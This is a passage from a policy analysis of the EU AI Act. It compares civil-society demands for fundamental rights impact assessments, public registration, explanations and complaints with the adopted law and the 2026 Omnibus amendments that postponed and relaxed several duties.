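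The AI Act and the GDPR also define high risk differently. He gave the example of interview scheduling, which would count as high-risk under the Act but probably not under the GDPR. The example shows that the duties differ, but it also helps the other side, since few people would think setting appointment times needs a full rights assessment.

Lawrence-Archer argued that even when a DPIA is required, it tends to concentrate on privacy and data security. He cited official guidance from France, the Netherlands and Ireland that emphasised risks such as data leaks. However, EU data protection authorities had stated in 2017 that a DPIA could also consider discrimination and freedom of speech. He acknowledged that he could not prove what the assessments covered in practice, because organisations rarely publish them and courts have seldom examined their contents.

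His strongest argument concerned what happens after an assessment. Under the GDPR, an organisation consults the authority only if its DPIA shows that the risk would be high without measures to reduce it, and it is up to the authority to stop the processing. Article 29a put the responsibility on the deployer, which could not start using the system without a plan to reduce the harms.

On providers' duties, Lawrence-Archer shared the coalition's view that risk depends on context. A system that predicts problem-solving skill, for example, might set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs. He added that incident reports come only after someone has suffered harm. He saw the provider's risk assessment as a starting point for the deployer's FRIA.

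On cost, he replied that Parliament already allowed deployers to carry out a FRIA and a DPIA together. Combining them would avoid some duplicate work, but a large company would still have to notify outside organisations and wait six weeks, even for a fairly harmless system. A simpler procedure for such systems would have met this objection better than relying on the DPIA, which might not apply.

Two and a half years into the legislative process, Panoptykon joined EDRi, Amnesty International and others in an open letter asking Parliament to defend its proposed bans and the FRIA against attempts to dilute them in exchange for a deal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished the letter as *Civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong on AI Act*.

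## What the final law delivered and how it was revised in 2026

The December 2023 deal kept some version of each main safeguard the coalition had asked for: the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), registration by deployers, a right to an explanation and a right to complain. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), a press release from the day after the deal, acknowledged some gains for fundamental rights but said the law as a whole had fallen short of its potential. ECNL took a similar view four days later, when it had only press releases and media reports to go on.

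The European AI Fund collected more specific reactions. AlgorithmWatch welcomed the FRIA but objected that developers would have a say in whether their own systems counted as high-risk. ECNL warned that the FRIA would mean little unless the law set criteria for it or required the Commission to write guidelines with civil society. CDT Europe, another digital-rights group, wanted anyone claiming that a system was not high-risk to prove it with a FRIA. That would have made the exemption harder to abuse, but it is hard to reconcile with the coalition's argument that a provider cannot foresee how others will use its system.

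One Polish press headline on Panoptykon's comments presented the law as Europe's answer to Chinese-style social engineering, and another warned that some businesses would not meet its requirements. No verdict on the law from Głowacka herself is known.

The coalition published its own assessment on 3 April 2024, based on the text of 6 March. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) went through the coalition's demands one by one. It lists 11 contributors, including Karolina Iwańska for ECNL, but not Głowacka or anyone else from Panoptykon. The analysis also credits every organisation in the coalition, and its verdicts are the coalition's.

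### The assessment that survived

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Most private employers therefore don't have to complete one. Those covered must complete it before they first use an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure.

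The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It names the groups likely to be affected, a requirement worded much like the coalition's 2022 draft, and the specific harms they risk. It explains how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template.

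The final law left out several parts of Parliament's version. It does not require deployers to have a plan for reducing harms before they start using a system, and nothing in Article 27 stops them from going ahead without one. It also dropped the six-week consultation, which Amnesty International says was removed late in the negotiations. The coalition mainly objected that deployers must list risks but have no explicit duty to decide whether those risks are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible.

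That is a fair reading of Article 27, though other rules provide some of the missing protection. Discrimination remains illegal whatever the assessment concludes, and Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system's use poses a serious enough risk to people's rights. But a welfare office could predict that its system will wrongly refuse some claimants, describe a complaints procedure for them and then start using the system.

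The final law kept Parliament's rule that deployers may reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on the provider's assessment. This saves work where many offices use one tool in the same way. It also lets deployers rely on the provider, which, in the coalition's view, knew least about the circumstances of use.

### What the public can look up

Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 49*, the only deployers that must record their use of an Annex III system in the EU database are public authorities and those acting on their behalf, with the same exception for critical infrastructure. Parliament had also wanted the largest online platforms to register. The provider's entry covers the product, and the public authority's entry includes summaries of its FRIA and of any data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

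The duty to assess and the duty to publish therefore cover different organisations. A bank must complete a FRIA for its credit-scoring system, but it does not register as a deployer, so it reports the results only to the authority. The coalition's statement that deployers must "in principle" publish a summary is true only of public authorities.

Systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section closed to the public, with fewer details. The coalition objected that people would not learn that an authority was using such a system. A suspect who knows how a detection tool works may be able to evade it, but that is a much stronger reason to withhold technical details than to hide the system's existence.

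Article 49 requires providers of exempt systems to register them in the closed section when supplying police or migration authorities. The coalition overstated the exemption when it wrote in its analysis that these providers would not have to register.

Konopczyński's worry about national registers also partly came true. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, systems for utilities such as gas and electricity belong in national databases.

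### Systems that providers exempt themselves

Article 6(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, sets out four kinds of task that can take a listed system out of the high-risk category. These are performing a narrow procedural task, doing preparatory work, improving something a person has already finished (such as the wording of a letter), and detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. A tool that detects departures might flag that a teacher has marked one student unusually harshly, provided that it does not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.

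The FRIA and the right to an explanation apply only to systems classified as high-risk. If a provider wrongly exempts a tool that sorts benefit claims, the welfare office that buys it has no duty to assess it, and the claimants have no right under the Act to an explanation. The coalition concluded that risk classification had become "a self-regulatory exercise". The rule that profiling is always high-risk limits the harm, because software that evaluates individual claimants or applicants will usually profile them.

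### Explanations and complaints

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. As in Parliament's version, the right also covers decisions that a human formally makes, which closes the gap in the GDPR that worried the coalition.

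The required explanation is less detailed than the coalition wanted. The deployer must give clear and meaningful information about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Parliament's text had also covered the input data, which someone would need in order to notice that the system had recorded their disability or work history incorrectly. People may be able to get this data through the GDPR's right of access to personal data, but only by making a separate request. Amnesty International questioned whether people would get usable explanations from deployers in practice.

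Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The coalition objected that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints, but a foundation such as Panoptykon is a legal person, so it can complain without finding a victim first. The final law therefore gave campaigners more in this respect than Parliament's text had, but it did not give them an express right to represent someone in a complaint.

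Under Article 85, the authority must take complaints into account in its supervision and handle them under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline, and it omits the right Parliament had proposed for complainants to go to court if the authority fails to act. A complainant may therefore supply useful evidence and still have no enforceable right to an answer.

National law can fix this. While Poland was drafting its law on AI supervision, the Polish Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2025) raised the matter with the digital affairs ministry, arguing in an opinion of 3 March 2025 that Article 85 obliges the national legislature to create a properly designed complaint procedure. On that view, naming an authority and giving it an address for complaints is not enough.

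### Four deployers under the adopted law

The adopted law sets different rules for a benefits office, a private recruiter, a bank and a police force. The coalition's demands would have required all four to assess their systems, register their use publicly and explain their decisions on request.

| Deployer and use | FRIA | Registration of the use | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office deciding who is eligible | Yes | Public, with a summary of the FRIA | Yes |
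| Private recruiter ranking applicants | No | No | Yes |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Police force assessing the risk of reoffending | Yes | Closed to the public | Yes, but other laws may restrict it |

The benefits office's obligations come closest to what the campaign wanted. If it used a scoring system like the Polish one, it would probably have to name disabled people as an affected group and publish a summary of the risks it found. It would not have to consult a disability organisation, or change its plans if the assessment showed that clerks were likely to accept every score.

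The recruiter's case shows the largest unmet demand. The provider has to register the recruitment software, and the employer has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. But a journalist or trade union has nowhere to look up which employers use the software. The GDPR will often require a DPIA here, but as Lawrence-Archer noted, organisations rarely publish them.

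No obvious principle explains why the bank must do more than the recruiter, since losing a job can harm someone as much as losing a loan. The bank's assessment is also of limited use to its customers, who cannot read it and so cannot compare its predictions with what happens to people like them.

Oversight of the police force depends almost entirely on the supervisor. The entry in the closed section omits the FRIA summary, and the force may skip notifying the authority of its assessment if it has permission to use a system urgently for exceptional reasons of public security. A suspect can ask for an explanation, but EU or national law may limit the answer. Outsiders can check least in policing and migration, the fields where the coalition considered the risks to rights greatest.

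### The postponement of 2026

Most of the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Negotiators had provisionally agreed the regulation on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Foo Yun Chee reported for Reuters that critics saw Europe giving in to large technology companies, while Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, emphasised the savings in recurring administrative costs.

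The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postpones the application of the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The third section includes Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so that requirement is delayed by 16 months. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the three sections apply from 2 August 2028.

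The lawmakers' main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. These are good reasons to delay a provider's testing and documentation duties, but they are less convincing for the FRIA, since a welfare office needs no technical standard to work out whom its system will affect. Still, the FRIA draws on information from the provider, whose duty to supply it has also been delayed, and the deployer must submit the results on a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop.

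The postponement does not cover Articles 49 (registration), 71 (the database), 85 (complaints) and 86 (explanations), so their general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But registration and explanations depend on a system's classification under Article 6, which is postponed. However, someone can already complain about a breach of a rule that applies now, such as the ban on social scoring.

### Systems already in use

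A less conspicuous rule in Article 111 may matter more than the delay. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act already contained this exception, with a cut-off in August 2026. The Omnibus moved the cut-off to December 2027, so systems released in those 16 months can also qualify.

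The European Parliament and Council also clarified that the exception applies to a type and model of system and depends on when the first unit went on sale. If a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, an employer could buy a copy in 2031 and the high-risk rules would still not apply. Read literally, the exception would also cover the applicant's right to an explanation, because it concerns the whole Act, not just the provider's duties. The bans and the GDPR would still apply.

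Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An unemployed person whose job centre now uses a scoring system might wait until then for the protection the coalition first demanded in 2021. Private deployers have no equivalent deadline. Developers update software often, so many systems may lose the exception, but the rule also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old system to make it fairer.

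### What else the Omnibus changed

Providers that exempt their own systems under Article 6(3) must still register them, but with less information. The Omnibus deletes two items from the list reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 8*: a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the member states where it is available. The entry still names the condition the provider relies on, such as a preparatory task. A campaigner in Warsaw could therefore learn from the entry which condition the provider claims, but not why the provider thinks it applies or whether the system is available in Poland.

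The lawmakers argued that lighter registration was proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That assumes the provider has classified the system correctly, which outsiders would want to check. National authorities can still request a provider's full assessment, but they may not know which assessments to request, and outside complaints would have been one way to find out.

The change to Article 27 is milder. If a DPIA already covers part of the FRIA, the deployer may refer to it or copy the relevant passages. This addresses the companies' complaint about duplicate paperwork, but the deployer must still cover whatever the DPIA leaves out. Busy officials may copy the sections on privacy and add little about equal treatment or access to benefits.

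Another amendment could improve assessments because it lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A benefits office could use such data to check whether its system refuses disabled claimants more often than others. The office would have to meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards, and the new article does not require it to run such a check.

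The Omnibus also relaxed the rule on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, the Act does little to stop officials from deferring to the computer, as many Polish clerks did.

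Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, keep their access to documents produced under the Act. The European Parliament and Council changed the procedure so that these bodies now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. The authority and the requesting body must also cooperate. The change may help a small equality body that a large company would otherwise ignore, but it also makes that body depend on how quickly the authority works.

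Complainants may also have to deal with more than one supervisor. The Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If a recruitment tool of this kind treats an applicant unfairly, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises the employer that used the tool. The applicant, who may know only that the application failed, would have to work out whether the developer or the employer had broken the rules, or complain to both supervisors.
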